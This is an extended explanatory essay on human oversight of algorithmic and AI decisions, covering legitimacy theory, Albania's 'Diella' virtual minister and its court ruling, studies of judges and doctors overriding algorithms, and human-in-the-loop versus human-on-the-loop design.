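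She may also choose to do whatever the system recommends. It would be strange for a principle meant to protect her to forbid that, but she has to know that she is making a choice. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, in which a person faces a momentous choice as their own, and drifting into a future through inertia or procedure. If the screen lists surgery as "the treatment plan" and puts radiotherapy two menus down, the singer may sign the form without having opted for surgery.

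A patient's authority over her own treatment doesn't extend to other people's. She can refuse an intensive-care bed, but she can't assign herself one that another patient needs.

### Power over other people

Patients A and B can't both control who gets the bed, so personal autonomy can't settle who should get it. When a decision binds people who disagree, political philosophers usually ask for public justification (reasons those people could accept or at least examine) and self-government (some share in making the rules).

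The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), modelled his argument on Estlund's. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government that relies on algorithms. Simplified, the argument runs:

1. Public decisions are fully legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they come about.
2. Relying on algorithms that people can't follow reduces their ability to do either.
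3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even when the decisions are good.

Danaher considers two responses. Governments could resist by keeping such algorithms out of public decisions, but they might then get worse outcomes. Or they could accommodate the algorithms by having people review the results, enhancing human mental abilities, giving citizens tools to watch those in power, or forming closer partnerships between people and machines. He doubts that either response will work without sacrificing other things people value. Human review, for example, doesn't restore much participation if the reviewers can't follow the reasoning.

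The legal scholar Cary Coglianese is much more hopeful. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he argues that automation could serve two long-standing aims of American administrative law, expertise and democratic accountability. An agency that fines a food processor for storing perishable food too warm has to show that its thermometer is accurate, not explain exactly how it works. He thinks an agency could justify an algorithm in much the same way, by describing its type, disclosing its objective and showing that it meets that objective at least as well as the current process. Legislators may also state their aims more clearly, because an algorithm's objective has to be defined mathematically. An algorithm also offers fewer opportunities for corruption than thousands of officials do, provided its designers and overseers follow the law.

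The thermometer comparison works for predictions. Coglianese mentions that the US Veterans Administration adopted an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of suicide because it did this better than experienced psychiatrists. But an inspector can't use a thermometer to decide how cold the food must be. A regulator has to set that limit, and the hospital's equivalent is the cap on how many life-years the software counts for each patient. Danaher's worry is most serious when a supplier sets the cap privately. It is much less serious when a public body has argued over the cap, published it and kept the power to change it, even though most citizens will understand the software no better.

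In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that good ends aren't enough to justify power over others. The right people must hold that power, and they must exercise it through legitimate procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether power meets these conditions, so Lazar concludes that the powerful owe the political community explanations of their decisions and of the software behind them.

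Explanations to individuals alone can't show how a rule treats different groups. Suppose an agency refuses 3,000 applicants for housing support and truthfully tells each of them that their income was too irregular. None of them can tell from their own letter that the rule refuses seasonal workers three times as often as others, but a journalist with the rule and the overall figures could find this out in an afternoon.

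Lazar requires only that competent outsiders be able to check a system, not that everyone understand it. This weakens the objection that few people can follow a tax code or a central bank's forecasts, so he asks for more than ordinary government provides. A stronger objection is that a system outsiders can check may be less accurate. If the most accurate system wrongly refuses 40 families in 10,000 and the best system that outsiders can follow wrongly refuses 60, then choosing the second means 20 more families are wrongly refused. A community could reasonably choose either system, but it can't make that choice if the agency doesn't disclose the difference.

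### The person on the receiving end

A hospital can time its doctors' approvals, test whether they catch errors and make sure they can open the survival estimates, but all of these checks are about the doctors. Ji complains that writing on human oversight usually focuses on whether the judge, physician or recruiter using the system exercises sound judgment. He thinks the central question is whether the person subject to that judgment can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

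The complaint is a good one. A hospital's doctors could pass every test even if A's family had no way to learn about the cap on life-years or object to it. Ji points out that somebody may already have turned need into a predicted cost and merit into a score by the time a doctor is involved. Better oversight at the last stage won't reopen those choices.

Still, a careful operator does protect the person affected, who usually can't check the software. Ji credits researchers who work on recourse with considering that person too. They study what someone could change to get a different result, but he adds that they usually start after somebody has fixed the target. A refused borrower might learn that another €200 a month would have secured the loan, but not why the lender counts seasonal earnings at half their value. Affected people can't all have the final say, since A and B want the same bed,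 but they can have a hearing, and their community can help write the rule.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and free them entirely from corruption. The government gave no details about human oversight or the risk that someone might manipulate the system.

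Rama's argument was about honesty more than intelligence. In a January 2026 interview quoted in ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he called Albania a country of cousins and said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. This is Coglianese's point about corruption, applied to a country where it is clearly relevant. It also has the gap that Estlund identified, because being impossible to bribe doesn't give anyone the right to be a minister.

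Diella formally received far less power than Rama had announced. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) describes two presidential decrees, one of 12 September 2025 appointing the prime minister and one of 15 September appointing the cabinet. Both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or the law.

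The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule that it could review. It also held that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state institutions, so it did not examine the merits of their claims. But it did find that Diella is an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and that the decrees did not make it a member of the cabinet.

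Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges also discussed AI in government more generally. They said that a technological system can't create, expand, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to officials. Officials remain responsible for how they use AI to exercise those powers. Institutions must also be able to suspend a system if there is a risk that someone has tampered with its data.

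According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court reasoned that the eligibility rules for office don't apply to Diella because it is a program, not a person. That is sound as law, but it lets a government call software a minister without meeting the tests for appointing one. The two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, objected to this. 24 Orë reports their view that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a question of image.

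The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes. A year after the announcement, Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that Diella's role in procurement was still uncertain and the project still in development. Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built Diella over alleged tender rigging. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), which relays the findings of a network of investigative journalists, reports no convictions, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders.

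Even an unproven allegation of this kind shows that, although a machine can't take bribes, the people who write its criteria, supply its data and maintain its software could still be tempted to. The court's ruling keeps formal authority with officials, but Diella could still gain de facto authority if they always approved the bidder it ranked first.

### Which humans?

Human primacy requires that people have the final say, but it doesn't specify which people. A city might hire a company to decide applications for housing support. The company's software recommends a result and a company employee approves or overrides it, so a human is in the loop in every case. The residents have never voted on the software's scoring rule and can't read it. They also can't remove the employee, whose manager wants to keep the contract.

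In a neighbouring city, the council debates a rule, publishes it and lets software apply it without a person involved. Residents can appeal a refusal to a city official, and they can vote out the councillors who wrote the rule. A strict requirement for a human in every decision would permit the company's system, which has one, and rule out the council's, over which residents have more control.

The law sometimes requires a particular person to consider a matter personally. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 Australian case about a site that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the responsible minister to consider the representations people had made about the site, and he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the issues they raised. Staff could help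 him find out what the documents contained, but he couldn't simply adopt their assessment of the arguments. Other people were already involved in the process, but the minister, whom Parliament had named, hadn't considered the representations himself.

The right person also needs enough time to decide. Pasquale applies the case to Nevada's plan to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefits, which the state expected to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee, the official whom the law appoints, would review each recommendation, but it is doubtful how much of a contested case anyone can consider in five minutes. Pasquale also relays a warning that courts can't substitute their own judgment for the referee's, so if the referee merely signs the recommendation, the claimant may not get a person's judgment later either. He doesn't demand human review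 everywhere. He accepts that an automatic ticket for a driver filmed running a red light needs little explanation, and that software may issue a fishing licence if the applicant can appeal to a person.

Giving the public a say also has problems. A majority could vote to put the elderly last for every bed, a hospital can't hold a referendum before each urgent decision, and the public shouldn't have a vote on the singer's throat. These are reasons to limit what a majority may impose and to let doctors apply a public rule to the patients in front of them. They aren't reasons to leave the rule to whoever writes the software, because although an engineer who sets the cap on life-years is human too, patients can't vote her out.

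## Does a human final say improve decisions?

People can be entitled to the final say and still use it badly. Doctors who can overrule a hospital's software may save some patients by correcting its mistakes and lose others by rejecting good recommendations. Whether the overrides do more good than harm depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the doctors can tell when it is.

### When overrides help

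Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit a patient to intensive care. Overriding a wrong answer makes it right, and overriding a right answer makes it wrong. Let *p* be the AI system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The reviewer removes *p* × *h* from the error rate and adds (1 − *p*) × *f*, so the final error rate is:

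*p* − *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Review therefore helps only if *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If the system is wrong for 5% of 10,000 patients (*p*), it makes 500 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of them (*h*) leaves 300. If she also changes 3% of the 9,500 correct answers to wrong ones (*f*), she adds 285 errors, and the error rate rises to 5.85%, higher than the system's 5%. If *f* is 1%, she adds only 95, and the error rate falls to 3.95%. With these values of *p* and *h*, her review reduces errors only if *f* is below about 2.1%.

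Review helps when more than half of the overrides are right. In the first case, 200 of her 485 overrides are right (41%), and in the second, 200 of 295 are right (68%).

A reviewer can go from useful to harmful without changing at all, because the system improves. The table keeps *h* at 40%:

| Error rate without review | With review, *f* = 3% | With review, *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
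| 5% | 5.85% | 3.95% |
| 1% | 3.57% | 1.59% |

When the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, even the more careful reviewer makes the results worse, because for every mistake she could correct, there are 99 correct answers she could wrongly change.

Reviewers can still improve on a good system's decisions when they have information it lacks. The doctor who overrode the system only when she had seen a test result it lacked cut the error rate from 10% to 7%.

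### Experiments with people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis is close to a test of the human final say.

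The results comprise 370 effect sizes, measured as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much scores typically vary). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

These results don't conflict. If people alone get 60% of cases right, the AI alone gets 80% and the two together get 75%, then the combination is 15 points better than people alone and 5 points worse than the AI alone.

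People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so their changes to the AI's answers must have introduced four more errors per hundred than they corrected. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either did separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people may be poor at checking a system that outperforms them, but this is only a hypothesis.

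The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as someone choosing between patients A and B would. They showed a gain when people were creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These averages are not a reliable forecast for any particular hospital, because the experiments' results varied enormously and many participants were crowdworkers or students. Using the better of two measured scores as the standard also makes it slightly too hard to beat, because the better score tends to include some good luck.

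The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis showed no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been the start of an improvement. Newer evidence doesn't support that, however. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

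Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis allow that second comparison. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis agrees with the earlier, conventional review, which makes a large error less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Both analyses offer some evidence that dividing the work might improve decisions. In most of the earlier decision experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and the person then chose between the answers. In the newer studies, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. A hospital could, for example, have software estimate survival and doctors check facts the software doesn't have. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such patterns don't establish causes, since studies that divide the work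 may also differ in other ways.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail decisions in US courts provide real-world evidence. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and often whether to require money as a condition. The judge risks releasing someone who will miss a court date or commit a new crime, or jailing someone who would have done neither.

In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors estimated how well an algorithm would do at deciding which defendants to jail before trial. In one policy simulation, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The algorithm decided alone, so the study left open whether a judge who could see its advice would do better still.

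Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. Judges could override its recommendations for any reason. They overrode about 12% of those for release and more than half of those for detention, or 18% overall.

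A judge who releases more people will see more of them misbehave, even if she chooses them well. To avoid confusing leniency with poor prediction, Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 out of 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if she had released the 83 with the lowest risk scores.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

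The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, but they made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

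A court that wanted to give the final say only to judges who use it well couldn't easily identify them from their CVs. Judges who used it well and those who didn't had similar demographics, political affiliations and experience. The only notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would have to evaluate each judge's overrides over many cases, then explain to defendants why some judges may depart from the algorithm and others may not.

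These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. The study is good evidence against hurried overrides, but weaker evidence of how well the same judges could decide with half an hour and a defence lawyer who knew the case.

### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomised trial can test directly whether giving judges an algorithm's advice improves their decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, together with a recommendation.

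The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge wasn't shown it and about 25% when the judge was, so the judge paid some attention to it. But the advice made no significant difference to how often the judge wrongly released somebody or wrongly demanded cash bail.

The algorithm's recommendations would have done worse on their own. They were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well if released, especially among non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to act as the judge. It too was harsher and less accurate. (Llama 3 is several generations old by now, so this isn't much of a guide to current models.)

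The Wisconsin trial differed from the mid-Atlantic study in its algorithm, its courts and what it compared, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Angelova and her co-authors held the release rate fixed and tested only how well the algorithm ranked defendants. The Wisconsin researchers tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, including the level of risk that triggered cash bail. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge and still recommend cash bail at the wrong level of risk. Where that is the problem, officials could change the level without asking a judge to review each ranking.

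The researchers also tried to work out when judges should see the advice. Their best rule was to show it only for defendants with very high scores, which improved accuracy by just one percentage point.

In Utah, judges were harsher than the system's recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial with 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files without a hearing. The recommendation favoured release but the judge set cash bail in 53% of cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, and in 46% of cases where the judge did. The same kind of advice would therefore push decisions towards leniency in Utah and towards harshness in Wisconsin.

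Judges also respond to recommendations for reasons besides accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* describes a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may change the consequences judges face for their decisions. A release is presumably easier to defend if the algorithm also favoured it.

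Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards the judges returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct hardly changed. So a judge may stop overriding the algorithm without learning anything new about the defendant.

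*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That should disappoint people who expected the tools to reform the courts and worry anyone who expected human judgment and software to correct each other's mistakes.

### Doctors who depart from the advice

The medical studies that Angelova and colleagues review are also mixed. In 2021, Abaluck and co-authors studied doctors who departed from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit didn't justify most departures, and many doctors did no better than chance. In 2022, however, Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

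Departing from one of those guidelines, like overriding an AI system, requires judging whether a general rule fits a particular patient. In 2023, Agarwal and co-authors tested algorithmic predictions directly with professional radiologists. On average, the predictions didn't make the radiologists more likely to reach the right decision unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

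A radiologist who has only the scan is doing the same job as the software, often less accurately. If she also has the patient's history, she can add information the software lacks, as in the example of the unseen test result. A hospital that wants useful overrides should check what its doctors know that the system doesn't before asking them to approve its recommendations.

### From better results to a duty to automate

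Some lawyers go further and conclude from such evidence that people should have no right to a human decision. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese builds on Aziz Huq's case against such a right and argues that people should insist on better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. His reasoning is that a right to a human decision entitles people to a worse one if a machine does better in the ways that matter.

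Coglianese accepts that people may do better at unusual cases and fundamental value choices, so he doesn't propose to automate everything. He also wants governments to test and audit their tools. But he thinks calls for human decisions may eventually give way to a legal or moral right to machine decisions. He points to eBay, which offers an automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are reportedly more inclined to come back to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

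Shoppers' loyalty is weak evidence about criminal courts, because people can't choose to take their case elsewhere. The comparison is fairer for a benefits office with a backlog of several years, where a claimant might well prefer an automated answer this week to a careful human one years from now.

Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that the law should recognise a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, where it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would forbid human intervention. She observes that legislators have considered many proposals to restrict AI in high-stakes decisions but virtually none that would require it when it is safer. She sees a double standard, because people condemn a machine for its failures without asking how often a person would have failed.

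Her remedy is to compare people and machines on six points:

- performance now, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people each can serve
- how far others can understand the decisions
- how easily others can trace failures
- the prospects for improvement
- who is liable when something goes wrong

This list is better than accuracy alone. A hospital with one specialist for 300 patients, for example, has to compare the software with the care those patients would otherwise get, which may not include a specialist.

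Lobel's favourite precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. Pilots therefore have to let the autopilot fly when a small mistake would be most dangerous. But a rule that bars doctors from deciding who gets a bed is different, because holding an altitude is a narrow task with an uncontroversial aim, and the pilots stay in the cockpit.

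Her evidence on cars is weaker. She cites the US road safety agency's figure that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes. The figure doesn't measure how many of those crashes self-driving cars would have avoided, or how many new ones they would cause.

The bail studies also make a general duty to automate hard to defend. In the mid-Atlantic city, it would have stopped the 90% of judges whose overrides did harm, but also the 10% whose overrides helped. In Dane County, it would have replaced the judge with a less accurate algorithm. Angelova and her co-authors conclude that no single oversight policy is right everywhere, because the right policy depends heavily on the skill of the people involved. Any duty to automate would require testing the particular tool against the people it would replace, and testing again whenever either changed.

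Under such a duty, people would still control what they delegate to machines, because the legislature that imposed the duty could repeal it. But Lobel's proposal is incompatible with requiring a person in every consequential decision. It would also conflict with a list of decisions reserved for people if a machine proved better at any of them.

### Better by whose standard?

Coglianese's and Lobel's arguments both depend on knowing which decisions are better. This was unusually easy in the mid-Atlantic city because the law gave bail judges one narrow aim, to release most defendants while minimising misconduct. Sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once, and Angelova and her co-authors say this makes the effect of those judges' overrides much harder to measure.

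Even at the bail stage, people can disagree about how to weigh the results. Imagine that judges working alone set cash bail for 50 of 100 defendants and 6 new crimes follow, while judges who use a score set it for 40 and 8 new crimes follow. With the score, ten fewer people face cash bail, but there are two more crimes. Using the score is an improvement only if imposing cash bail on one person is more than a fifth as bad as one crime.

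The Utah analysis shows this with real data. Imai and colleagues distinguish defendants who would behave well whatever the judge did, those who would reoffend unless given cash bail, those who would reoffend either way, and those whom cash bail would make worse. An ordinary risk score can't distinguish the second group from the third, because it only estimates what each defendant would do if released. The researchers then varied how much weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the harm of a new crime and the regret over detaining somebody needlessly. Whether judges did better with the score depended on those weights. The more weight the researchers gave to the harm of cash bail, the better the score looked, because it made Utah's judges more lenient.

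The claim that the machine decides better is incomplete until somebody has chosen the weights. A supporter of automation can reasonably answer that people should choose the weights and let software apply them, and Coglianese's exception for fundamental value choices allows for this.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The override condition requires someone to know which answers were right, and often nobody does. When a defendant is kept in jail, the records can't show whether he would have missed his court date if released. If a doctor gives a bed to patient A instead of patient B, against the system's advice, and B dies, the death doesn't show whether B would have lived with the bed.

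Researchers need assumptions or clever designs to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Because chance largely determined which judge heard a case, Angelova and her co-authors could use lenient judges' results to estimate the outcomes that stricter judges never saw. Without this method, they could say only that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%, a range that covers the extremes in which all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. The estimate of 90% therefore depends heavily on the method being sound, although several alternative versions of the method gave similar results.

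The Wisconsin design needs fewer assumptions because the researchers randomly chose which cases came with advice. They could therefore measure how the advice affected the judge's accuracy. They could only calculate a range for how accurate the algorithm would have been alone, because it never decided any cases. The judge was clearly better than the algorithm if needless cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date, or 0.35 times as much as a missed violent crime. Below those ratios, the researchers couldn't tell which was better.

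A hospital could run the same kind of trial by showing doctors the recommendation in a random half of cases and leaving every decision to them. This would test whether the advice helps without letting software make life-or-death decisions.

### Rare disasters and changed conditions

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk of rare, terrible mistakes. If a trial of 1,891 cases passes without a disaster, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 630. A system that causes one disaster in 10,000 cases would pass such a trial about five times in six, but would cause about 100 disasters a year if it handled a million cases annually.

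That can change whether a reviewer is worth having. The reviewer with *f* = 3% added 85 ordinary mistakes in 10,000 cases. If she also prevents the one disaster in those cases, she is worth having as long as the disaster is worse than the 85 mistakes combined. A wrong dose that reaches a whole ward might be that bad. But somebody has to show that she would catch it, because overseers do let errors through. She might also cause a disaster by overriding a correct warning.

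Conditions can change after the trial too. If a new virus raises the system's error rate from 5% to 20%, the same reviewer, who was making the results slightly worse, now brings the error rate down to 14.4%. She improves the results once the system's error rate passes 7%. If nobody knows in advance when that will happen, a hospital might accept slightly worse results in normal times so that she is there when the system gets worse. With these figures, keeping her reduces errors overall if the system spends more than about 13% of its time at the 20% error rate.

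This assumes the reviewer is as good at spotting the new mistakes as the old ones, and she may not be. According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and co-authors tested this in 2021 on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. People working with the AI still did no better than the AI alone. If real outcomes are known quickly enough, regularly checking the system against them might reveal a change sooner than a reviewer who sees one case at a time.

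Sometimes the system becomes unavailable. The mid-Atlantic city suspended its algorithm in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person interviews with defendants. Police were still arresting people, and judges still had to decide whom to release. If the city had adopted a strict duty to automate ten years earlier, it would have needed an emergency exception and some judges who still knew how to make these decisions themselves.

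## How do human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs differ in practice?

The main difference between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs is that the first waits if the person does nothing, while the second goes ahead with the action. They can look equally safe on paper because both let a person stop a mistake.

### One action in both designs

Suppose the hospital's last intensive-care bed becomes free at 2:00 a.m. and the software picks patient B. With a human in the loop, the transfer goes like this:

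1. The software asks the doctor on duty to approve B.
2. The bed stays empty until she answers.
3. She approves B, or rejects the request and chooses A.
4. The software orders the transfer she has approved.

With a human on the loop, the order of events changes:

1. The software orders B's transfer and notifies the doctor.
2. Porters set off to move B.
3. The doctor can cancel the order before they arrive. After that, she would have to take B out of the bed.
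4. If she does nothing, B keeps it.

Now suppose the doctor is treating a cardiac arrest until 2:20. In the first design, the bed stays empty for 20 minutes while two people need it. In the second, B gets treatment straight away, which is better if the software chose correctly. But if a new test result shows that A should have had the bed, the doctor finds out when B is already on a ventilator.

Waiting for a person's approval is a safe default only when the delay itself is safe. Holding a letter for an hour usually harms nobody, but leaving an intensive-care bed empty for an hour might harm a patient who needs it.

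Requiring approval also delays every action, including the correct ones. Suppose a system takes 100 actions and gets 2 of them wrong. A reviewer who must approve each action catches 60% of the errors, while a supervisor who only watches stops 30% in time. Requiring approval then prevents 0.6 more errors per 100 actions. If each approval takes 10 minutes, the total delay is 1,000 minutes, so approval is worthwhile only if one error is worse than about 28 hours of waiting. That is probably true of a wrongly deleted patient record, but it isn't true of a misspelt appointment reminder.

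The two designs leave different evidence for assigning blame later. With a human in the loop, the log shows which doctor approved a bad transfer. If the doctor was on the loop and failed to cancel it, the only evidence is a notification that she may not have seen, and an investigator has to work out whether she could have noticed the problem and acted in time.

### Forty-eight seconds and eighty actions

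A reviewer with 600 approvals in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each if she does nothing else. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 in a shift, and the hospital needs 13 reviewers for all 600. With only one, it must accept a long queue or very quick checks.

A supervisor can fall behind even though she has no queue. If a system acts ten times a second and she needs eight seconds to notice a problem, decide to intervene and press the button, it will have acted 80 times before it stops. If she takes five minutes to notice the problem, it will have acted 3,000 times by then.

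Approving each action isn't a realistic alternative at that speed. At 48 seconds per approval, 480 people would have to work at once to keep up.

Engineers can reduce the damage by slowing the system down. At one action a second, the supervisor stops it after 8 actions instead of 80. Engineers can also hold every action for ten seconds, so that none of the 80 has taken effect when she presses the button, but this delays every correct action by ten seconds too.

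Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has done. If the 80 actions were drafting letters, the supervisor can delete the drafts, but if the system sent the letters, 80 people have them. Some actions can be undone only for a while. A wrong delivery address is easy to correct until the van leaves.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The border between the two designs runs through the middle:

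- Level 5: the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- Level 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
- Level 7: the computer acts and then tells the person what it did.

Human-in-the-loop corresponds to level 5. Human-on-the-loop covers level 6, and also level 7 if the person can still stop the system or reverse its action. At level 8 and above, the computer does not have to report anything to the person unless asked, which makes supervision difficult.

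A single number doesn't show which parts of a decision are automated, however. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the bed case, software may collect the records and estimate survival with no human involvement, then ask a doctor to approve the choice, so she is in the loop only for the choice.

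### Where the labels blur

Batch approval is formally a human-in-the-loop design, but a clerk who receives 600 payments in 12 batches of 50 has to click only 12 times. She could spend 40 minutes reviewing each batch (48 seconds per payment) or glance at the total and approve all 50. She also needs a way to remove one bad payment without rejecting the other 49.

A timed veto is a human-on-the-loop design, because the action goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. Yet a supervisor with 24 hours to veto one large payment has a much better chance of finding a mistake than a reviewer with 48 seconds to approve it. A supervisor with only two seconds to veto it has almost no chance.

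People can also approve a plan without approving its steps. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI agent, a system that can use software tools to carry out a task, to remove duplicate patient records. The agent proposes a sensible plan, and she approves it. At step 140, it merges the records of two different people who share a name and birthday. The manager was in the loop for the plan but at best on the loop for the merger, and it is hard to say that she approved the merger.

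A hospital that buys a "human-in-the-loop" system should ask what one approval covers, how long the reviewer has to answer, and what happens if she doesn't.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the automatic mode came from an earlier system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked in more crowded airspace, where friendly aircraft also flew.

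During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

The Tornado was returning on 22 March when a Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming towards them. The aircraft didn't answer an electronic identification request. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both airmen died. The minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft, and that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed.

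It isn't clear which mode the battery was using. The British account has the crew launching the missile, but a course presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) reports a belief that both shootings happened in automatic mode. If the crew did authorise the launch, they were in the loop, but that didn't help because the analysis had already misidentified the aircraft as a missile on their screen. They also had few ways to check. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit.

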